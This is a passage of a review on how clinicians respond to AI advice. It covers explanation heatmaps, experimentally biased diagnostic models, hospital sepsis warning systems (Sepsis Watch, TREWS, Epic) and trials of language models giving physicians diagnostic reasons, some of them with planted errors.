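The patients in the cases had acute respiratory failure, which means their lungs could not take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can all cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. If a doctor mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, the patient may get antibiotics instead of a drug that removes excess fluid.

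Clinicians read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and estimated how likely each of the three causes was. They judged two patients without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. For six more, they also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each cause. In three of these six cases, all the scores came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate. In the other three, the score for one cause was biased in one of the ways listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*:

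- pneumonia: a high score for every patient aged 80 or over
- heart failure: a high score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- COPD: a high score for every patient whose X-ray the researchers had altered with a filter

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two causes still came from the standard model.

Real models can pick up similar shortcuts from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that being female lowers the risk of heart failure.

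Clinicians in the heatmap group saw a heatmap whenever a score was above 50, according to a copy of the same trial record on BiotechHunter. To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. One of its heatmaps marks the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Bone density is a clue to age, but pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the marked areas were outside the lungs.

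The researchers measured accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The accuracies in the table are the baseline of about 73 per cent plus the reported changes in percentage points.

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline for all clinicians) | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 76% (+2.9) | 77% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 62% (−11.3) | 64% (−9.1) |

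The fall of 9.1 points comes from a HealthDay report in McKnight's Senior Living, which puts the benefit of adding heatmaps to biased advice at 2.3 points, not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected the heatmaps to restore part of the lost accuracy. The heatmaps may have helped slightly, but even a real benefit of 2.3 points would have restored only about a fifth of the loss.

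### Why the heatmaps did not warn clinicians

A heatmap that colours the collarbones can protect a clinician from a misleading score only if she knows that the colours mark what affected the score, notices that pneumonia would not show there, and concludes that the score is worthless. She then has to diagnose the patient without letting the score influence her.

Jabbour thinks the problem lies in the early steps, because "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". The accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because a clinician who ignored the heatmap would have given the same wrong answer as one who understood it but stayed anchored on the score.

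Some of the biases may also have been hard to show on a heatmap. A filter changes the whole X-ray, so there may be no area that would look obviously wrong if highlighted.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that post-hoc explanations often fail to reflect what a model computes. The pneumonia heatmap does not seem to have had this problem, since the model was responding to signs of age and the heatmap marked them.

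Clinicians may not have known that a model could make this kind of mistake. A clinician who knows about shortcuts could take the bright collarbones as a warning, but one who doesn't might dismiss them as a quirk of the display or assume the model had detected something she could not see.

The experiment did not compare informed clinicians with uninformed ones, but other evidence gives little reason to expect general knowledge of AI to help much. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. In one study, teaching participants about AI did not change their trust in it. In two others, participants who knew more about AI made decisions that were no better or even worse. A specific warning, such as "this model sometimes mistakes old age for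 pneumonia", might still help more than a general lesson.

Explanations have helped researchers find shortcuts in models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes one such case, in which a model relied on a priest's visit to predict deaths. But a researcher looking for faults can compare hundreds of predictions, and would notice if the explanations highlighted the bones in every old patient. Each clinician in the Michigan experiment saw biased scores for only three patients, and was asked to diagnose them.

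### Withholding the wrong scores

A clearer explanation might state in words that the pneumonia score depended on the patient's age. A clinician who then ignored the score completely would presumably do as well as if she had never seen it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested something close to this by removing wrong scores.

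The researchers asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for respiratory failure, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. One group saw all of the AI's scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could identify every wrong score, which a hospital could not do. They also withheld a few correct scores to imitate an imperfect system.

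The table covers only decisions for which the model's score was one of those the researchers had chosen to withhold.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given for a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given for a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the scores were missing, clinicians gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did without AI, but they left out necessary treatment more often. This increase was statistically significant, but the overall drop from 62 to 55 per cent was not.

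Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. Tiredness could have contributed too, because the cases without AI always came first.

Previous experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians cope with wrong scores. These scores lowered accuracy by 9 points among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool at work and by 12 points among the other 181. Withholding the scores restored all 9 points for the experienced clinicians but only 3 of the 12 for the others. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians.

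### A transparent model of apartment prices

The Michigan clinicians saw heatmaps of an opaque model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a readable model on lay people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Everyone received the same predicted prices, but only some participants could also see these amounts.

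The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For the rest, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Both versions added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers invented such an apartment and showed it near the end, after participants had seen the model's prices for many ordinary ones.

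People who could see the model's calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the $350,000 was on their screen. Participants who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so difficulty understanding the model does not explain this result. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions, but they followed it no more closely than participants who saw only the eight-feature model's output.

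A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people missed the odd combination of rooms because the extra information overwhelmed them. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and those who then saw its calculation corrected its errors better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. This suggests that a clinician might gain more from a warning that her patient is unusual than from more detail about the model's calculation.

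Clinicians might not respond to a transparent model the way participants did in the first two experiments. Those participants were online workers who were new to the model, received a flat $2.50, and lost nothing if they gave a bad estimate. A nurse who adds up the same score card every night is already familiar with its arithmetic, and her training helps her notice an unusual patient.

However, most people can tell without training that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, yet many participants still failed to correct the price enough. Making an estimate first may also help clinicians less than it seemed to help these participants, since it made little difference in Pesapane's experiment with radiologists.

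### Studies in which explanations helped

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants and found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. The nine include the 2023 Michigan experiment and Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays, so the review partly repeats evidence already described here.

Explanations had less consistent effects. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found a decline. Jackson and colleagues count the 2023 Michigan experiment among the six that found no effect. The antidepressant study also found no kind of explanation that reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

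In two of the five studies where explanations improved overall performance, they made clinicians do worse when the advice was wrong. Both results can occur if explanations make people more willing to follow a model whether or not it is right.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 per cent of patients, and an explanation persuades clinicians to follow it in 10 more of every 100 cases. If those ten cases are typical, clinicians will get nine of them right instead of one, so accuracy will rise by 8 percentage points. But if the model is wrong about most patients over 80, following it more often will lower accuracy for them, and a study that reports only average accuracy will show just the overall improvement.

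Some results are closer to what regulators want. In two studies, explanations that accompanied wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model was uncertain.

However, people sometimes accept advice even when they trust it less. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 invented cases, each with a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They accepted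 about 84 per cent of the right ones, if decisions that they failed to record in time count as rejections.

Choudhury and colleagues did not vary the explanations, but unlike any of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, theirs gave participants feedback, telling them after every case whether the recommendation had been right. The feedback had no obvious effect. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41 per cent) accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw, and participants accepted about 51 per cent of the wrong recommendations after that. The later cases may have been harder to judge, so feedback could have helped without lowering the acceptance rate.

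The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional credentials. No group judged the cases without advice. Some nurses may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they did not know the right one, in which case they would have made the same mistake alone.

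## Sepsis warning systems in working hospitals

Participants in Choudhury's pilot study learned after every case whether the advice had been right. Clinicians on a ward rarely find out so quickly, and with sepsis they may never know. Even so, hospitals have put sepsis warning systems into daily use. This section covers three systems whose calculations clinicians could not follow: Sepsis Watch at Duke University's hospital, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which a software company supplies to hospitals across the United States.

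### Why a sepsis warning is hard to check

Sepsis is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, but doctors do not agree on a single way to diagnose it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which sepsis experts from around the country reviewed patients' cases and often disagreed about who had sepsis.

A radiologist who doubts a program's suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but a physician who gets an early sepsis warning may examine the patient and find nothing wrong because the illness has not caused detectable signs yet. If she gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, she cannot tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked.

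A warning can also come too late to be useful and still look accurate in a study. Suppose a physician suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. If the model uses antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, its score may jump at 12:15, and the patient may meet the formal definition at two o'clock. The warning would count as nearly two hours early, even though the physician already suspected sepsis and had ordered treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this kind of mismatch in the Epic model.

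### Sepsis Watch

Sendak and colleagues developed Sepsis Watch and introduced it in Duke's emergency department. Every hour, a neural network calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical history, vital signs and laboratory results. The team did not try to explain individual scores, because they thought users could not reliably understand how such a network gets from its inputs to its output, and because regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause.

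The project began in 2016 with a proposal from front-line physicians. Clinicians felt that most failures to treat sepsis happened because staff did not follow up, rather than because nobody had noticed it. American hospitals must report how well they comply with a treatment protocol with dozens of steps in six hours, so the team designed most of the software to track whether staff had completed those steps.

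The team had learned from an earlier alert at the same hospital, which produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a small group of specialist nurses monitors a list of patients on a tablet and phones the emergency physician, who does not see the screen, about anyone at high risk.

Clinicians expected a model built on Duke's own patients to do better than one from elsewhere. Developers often measure accuracy by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Sepsis Watch reached 0.88 on patients whose data the developers had held back and 0.94 on emergency visits from a later six-month period. It then ran silently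 for three months, while clinicians who had helped design it tried it out.

The team summarised the results for staff on a single page modelled on a drug label. On it, they warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and stated that it gives no reasons for high scores. They also advised other hospitals to test the model on their own patients first. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later did this in the emergency departments of a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. At meetings, the Duke team presented cases the model had got wrong as well as its successes, and talked openly about switching it off if it did not meet their targets for improvement.

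Nurses could not diagnose or treat sepsis based on a score. A patient moved to the treatment list only after a physician agreed by telephone. Physicians needed this discretion because only about 20 per cent of patients above the high-risk threshold developed sepsis, so treating everyone above it would have meant treating about four people unnecessarily for each one who needed it.

The nurses also began reading the patient's chart before calling, which the designers had not planned, so that they could answer the physician's questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even though a model's outputs do not, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work, which the nurses did at Duke. The physician heard about a falling blood pressure or a rising temperature, which she could check, although these may not have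 been what raised the score. If she then ordered treatment, she may have been relying on the nurse's judgement as much as on the model.

Sendak and colleagues defend the use of an opaque model by comparing it to a laboratory test. A physician who orders a blood test often has little idea how the laboratory produces the result. But she knows how often the test misses disease or gives false alarms, and she relies on regulators to ensure that it is reliable. The researchers add that medicine often works without a full explanation, since nobody completely understands why sepsis develops.

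The comparison with laboratory tests holds only if someone does the regulators' job. Sendak and colleagues put so much effort into local checks because they accept that regulation of machine learning in hospitals is still at an early stage. A hospital that installed the same model without those checks could not use the comparison to justify it.

The developers' account draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist, but they wrote it together with her. They do not report how often physicians agreed with the nurses' calls or whether patients did better, which they left to a separate trial. The case shows that a hospital can routinely use an opaque model without explaining its scores. Because the developers had no version with explanations to compare, it does not show whether explanations would have helped.

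### TREWS

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed hospital where TREWS had replaced a much simpler tool. The earlier tool triggered a pop-up when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one sign of a failing organ. This rule was easy to understand, but clinicians found it unreliable and repetitive. One physician complained that "it kept telling you to reorder lactate every time you'd open the patient's chart", even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

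All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS, which learned patterns of risk from five years of patient records, to the old rule. Most could not say how the two differed in their logic, and some wrongly believed that TREWS, like the old rule, checked measurements against fixed limits. TREWS could show which measurements had counted most, but clinicians had little time to look at this. None thought understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision.

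Clinicians had other reasons to act on TREWS alerts. They had watched how the system behaved with different kinds of patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some had read about its validation. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the physician's own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts' sensitivity.

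The timing of the alerts probably helped too. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. The alerts came later as a result, but a physician could go to the bedside and see that something was wrong. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

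Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with it. Several were less confident that their colleagues would do the same. One predicted that many people would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing", and claimed to have seen this happen. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, forcing physicians to treat patients they believed did not have sepsis.

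Nobody reported that they themselves had stopped assessing patients. Over-reliance may have been rare at the hospital, or people may notice it more easily in others. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were about as confident after wrong advice as after none, so someone who relied too much on TREWS might not have realised it.

Over two years in five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, 53 per cent within an hour. This is a high response rate, since most systems get a response to only 6 to 45 per cent of their alerts or require dedicated staff. But an evaluation could record that the patient did not have sepsis, and only 38 per cent of the evaluated alerts ended in confirmed sepsis. If the same clinicians did the confirming, they rejected about six alerts in ten, which suggests that they were not simply agreeing with the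 system, though the figures do not show whether they rejected the right ones.

Henry and colleagues acknowledge that twenty interviews at one hospital cannot establish how common these views are. Several of the researchers worked at Johns Hopkins, where TREWS was developed, so clinicians may have been reluctant to criticise it to them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, had 42 per cent of the American market for acute-care hospitals in 2024, according to TechTarget. In 2018, it released a sepsis model that calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the model of apartment prices. It was opaque mainly because Epic kept the weights secret, and a statistician could have read it if the company had published them.

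Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, using close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

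The model raised an alert for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients, and 12 per cent of those with alerts had sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of all sepsis cases. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 181 had alerts, of whom 22 had sepsis, and another 44 had sepsis without an alert.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold cannot catch more sepsis cases, so the model would still have missed at least two thirds of them.

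Later studies of the first version gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent in two county emergency departments. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of the model's correct alerts gave no advance warning.

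Another Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, tested whether the model was repeating what clinicians already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model scored 87 per cent overall, 63 per cent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as the share of high-risk patients the model identified. But the university's description of the method indicates that they are probabilities of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without, so 53 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

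### How often clinicians acted on the alerts

Data on how clinicians respond to these alerts are patchy. The same commentary cites one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. *Alert to Action* covers sepsis alerts on the general wards of 14 Ochsner Health hospitals, which use Epic's records. Staff there acted on an average of 8.7 per cent of the alerts in March 2022 and 12.2 per cent in September, as the number of alerts per patient fell. The paper places that ratio in the top tenth of all Epic users.

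As with drug alerts, staff who act on few sepsis alerts are not necessarily making mistakes. If only one patient in eight with an alert has sepsis, as in the 2021 validation, nurses who acted on one alert in eight might be choosing exactly the right ones, or the wrong ones. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study, the model flagged only 183 (7 per cent) who had not received antibiotics in good time. A physician who ignored every alert would have lost a potentially useful warning only for these patients, though the delay in their treatment could have been serious.

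Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or interrupted urgent work. They also dismissed alerts when someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or when they were not on the patient's care team. They wanted to review the patient's information before deciding, but had to leave the alert window to see it. An explanation of the score might have helped when an alert conflicted with a clinician's assessment, but not with the other problems.

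Clinicians do not ignore alerts just because the model behind them is opaque. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses closed only 5.9 per cent of alerts from COMPOSER, a neural network, without acknowledging them. In over half of their responses, nurses chose an option promising to notify a physician immediately, though this does not prove that they did so. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so alert fatigue was much less likely than with frequent pop-ups.

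### The second version of the model

In 2022 Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. It corrects some faults that critics had found, such as the use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy figures from the four sites, with the alert threshold set so that the model flagged 60 per cent of patients with sepsis.

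| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |
| Organisations using it in August 2025, according to Epic | More than 100 | 95, with 731 hospitals |

The new version was more accurate at every site, but its calculation is harder to follow. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, so publishing them would help a clinician less than publishing the old model's weights. The new version also predicted sepsis fairly well before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such sign, depending on the site.

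These results may still be too favourable. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so cases that nobody treated could not count as misses. The new model was producing alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

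A sepsis model could also reasonably seem less accurate to a nurse who answers alerts one at a time than to a manager who sees results for whole hospital stays. At the University of Michigan, 13 per cent of the patients whom the new model flagged developed sepsis at some point. But the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and only one in 69 of the scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. In another validation of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays and 0.62 for single predictions.

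### Adoption by hospitals and trust by clinicians

Hospital managers decide whether to install a warning system, and their reasons may have little to do with what clinicians think of it. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and a US federal agency collects hospitals' reports on sepsis treatment and publishes its assessments. A hospital that already uses Epic's electronic records can get a sepsis model from Epic too. Duke's team built their own model, and spent six months in weekly calls with the hospital's technology department and its electronic records supplier. They also had to pass security reviews and load tests. Convenience therefore probably explains some of the Epic model's spread, although none of these studies asked managers why they chose it.

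Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the original Epic model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan validation. During those years, staff at some hospitals dismissed most of its alerts. The number of installations and the response rate give opposite impressions of the model's success, and neither measures its accuracy.

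Managers sometimes act on clinicians' complaints about sepsis alerts. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. At Duke, a committee of nurses, physicians and managers met every month to discuss such complaints and change how staff used the tool, so clinicians could influence the hospital's decision before they gave up on the alerts.

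The commentary on TREWS and the Epic model attributes much of TREWS's better performance to the involvement of clinicians from the start. But it also notes that the two systems differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals. The clinicians who praised TREWS may have liked being consulted, or may have noticed that its alerts were right more often.

### Learning to trust a tool by using it

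Many clinicians want to judge a tool by trying it on their own patients. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians about CONCERN, a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The clinicians trusted the model more when its predictions matched their own impression of the patient and less when they did not, although some treated the prediction as one more piece of data. The clinicians also wanted to understand what had contributed to a score, unlike those who used TREWS.

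How often a tool agrees with clinicians is a poor measure of how much it adds. CONCERN uses nurses' records because nurses write different notes and check vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient. Its predictions should therefore often match the nurse's worry. This may help a physician who has not spoken to the nurse, but the nurse may mistake the match for independent confirmation. Physicians could have come to trust the first Epic model in the same way, if its alerts matched suspicions they had already acted on. A warning is most valuable when it correctly contradicts the clinician, but a clinician who loses trust in the tool whenever they disagree may never learn that it was right.

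Clinicians also learn a model's accuracy slowly from experience when most alerts are false. If one in five of Duke's high-risk patients develops sepsis, a physician who receives ten calls has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of seeing no sepsis, even though the model is performing as expected. Another physician might see four cases in her first ten calls and greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. Sendak and colleagues suspect that staff trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later. This is encouraging, but they give no figures for the change.

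Clinicians who have never used a tool may expect to need more explanation than experienced users do. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 clinicians and support staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. The prototype displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus, with an explanation from LIME, which fits a small readable model to an opaque one. It contained three fixed examples, with no model running behind them.

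One participant, who described themselves as "inherently distrustful of AI", said they would be open to the tool if they could use it "in parallel with what I normally do" and see that it helped. Others also expected trust to come gradually. Participants called explanations essential, but one would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. Another could already judge the risk from the amount of virus in the patient's blood, so a risk score alone was of little use to them. They wanted to know how much of the risk came from homelessness, because a social worker might be able to find the patient housing.

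These were expectations about a tool nobody had used, while Henry and colleagues interviewed people who had worked with TREWS for months. The HIV clinicians might also lose interest in explanations once they were busy and had seen the tool perform well. But they have better reasons to want explanations than TREWS users do. A physician can check a TREWS alert at the bedside within minutes, whereas the HIV model was designed to predict the next four months, and its explanation could help staff decide what to do in the meantime.

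Running the HIV tool in parallel could give clinicians a clearer test than they get with sepsis. A physician could write down her own estimate before seeing the model's, then compare both with the patient's next blood tests. Each comparison would take months, and acting on a prediction could make it look wrong. If the model rated a homeless patient as high risk and the clinic found him a flat, his virus might stay under control because of the warning.

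## Language models that give reasons to physicians

A large language model can produce a whole written argument, whereas the HIV clinic's prototype listed the factors behind a risk score. The model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and it produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Suppose the junior doctor types in the details of a breathless patient. The reply might be that a blood clot in the lung is the most likely diagnosis because the patient has a fast pulse and recently took a flight, and that pneumonia fits less well because there is no fever.

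The doctor can follow every sentence of a language model's explanation, much as the nurse can follow her score card, but the calculation that produced it is as opaque as that of any network that reads X-rays.

### Stated reasons and the model's calculation

The reasons on the score card are the steps of its calculation, so if the nurse takes away the two points for fast breathing, the total has to fall from five to three. Removing a reason that a language model has stated may not change its answer. If the doctor deletes the flight from her description and asks again, the model may name the same diagnosis and give a different reason. The stated reason is another output of the opaque model, so it does not make the model interpretable.

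Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of reasoning, before they give an answer. The model uses these steps as input when it produces the final text, so they affect the answer, and they often make it more accurate. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the chain did not always represent how the model had reached its answer. The doctor may not see the chain at all, since some products show only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

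A language model's reason can be useful to a physician even if it doesn't describe the model's calculation. For example, she can take the patient's pulse and decide whether it points to a clot. The nurses who phoned physicians about Sepsis Watch scores gave reasons of this kind. However, a language model can produce equally fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent replies may contain unsupported claims and show little about where those claims came from.

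### Trials with GPT-4 and with planted errors

In an early trial, physicians gained little from a language model that scored higher than they did. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could use their normal reference works and had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

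For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored every part. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better). The researchers also entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, three times. Its median score was 92 per cent, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

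On average, the physicians would have scored higher if they had copied the answers the researchers got from the model. They may have read a good analysis and preferred their own, or they may never have seen one. Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, and they note that its output depends heavily on the wording of the question. A physician who asked about a single symptom would not have received a full analysis of the case. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for lists of findings, which a language model can produce in seconds.

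Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting that physicians benefit more if they are also trained in AI.

Physicians trained to use AI can still follow wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

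Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers, using much the same method as in Goh's trial.

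| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases for which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with wrong advice, nearly 29 points below the other group. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the errors probably lowered accuracy among those who consulted it by more than the averages suggest.

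The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from the right advice helping the other group. No group received a diagnosis without supporting text, so the trial cannot show whether the written reasons made physicians easier to mislead. It also cannot show how untrained physicians would have done on the same cases, because every participant had taken the course.

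Physicians seem to have relied too little on the model in Goh's trial and too much in Qazi's. One possible reason is that Qazi's participants received finished recommendations, while Goh's had to question the model to get an answer. The trials also used different models, cases and physicians, and neither involved treating patients.

### A system that shows its searches

Agentic systems can give physicians more to check than an argument. While working on a question, they can use tools such as a literature search, a medical calculator or an image-analysis program, and they may display what each tool returned. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested whether physicians trust such a system more.

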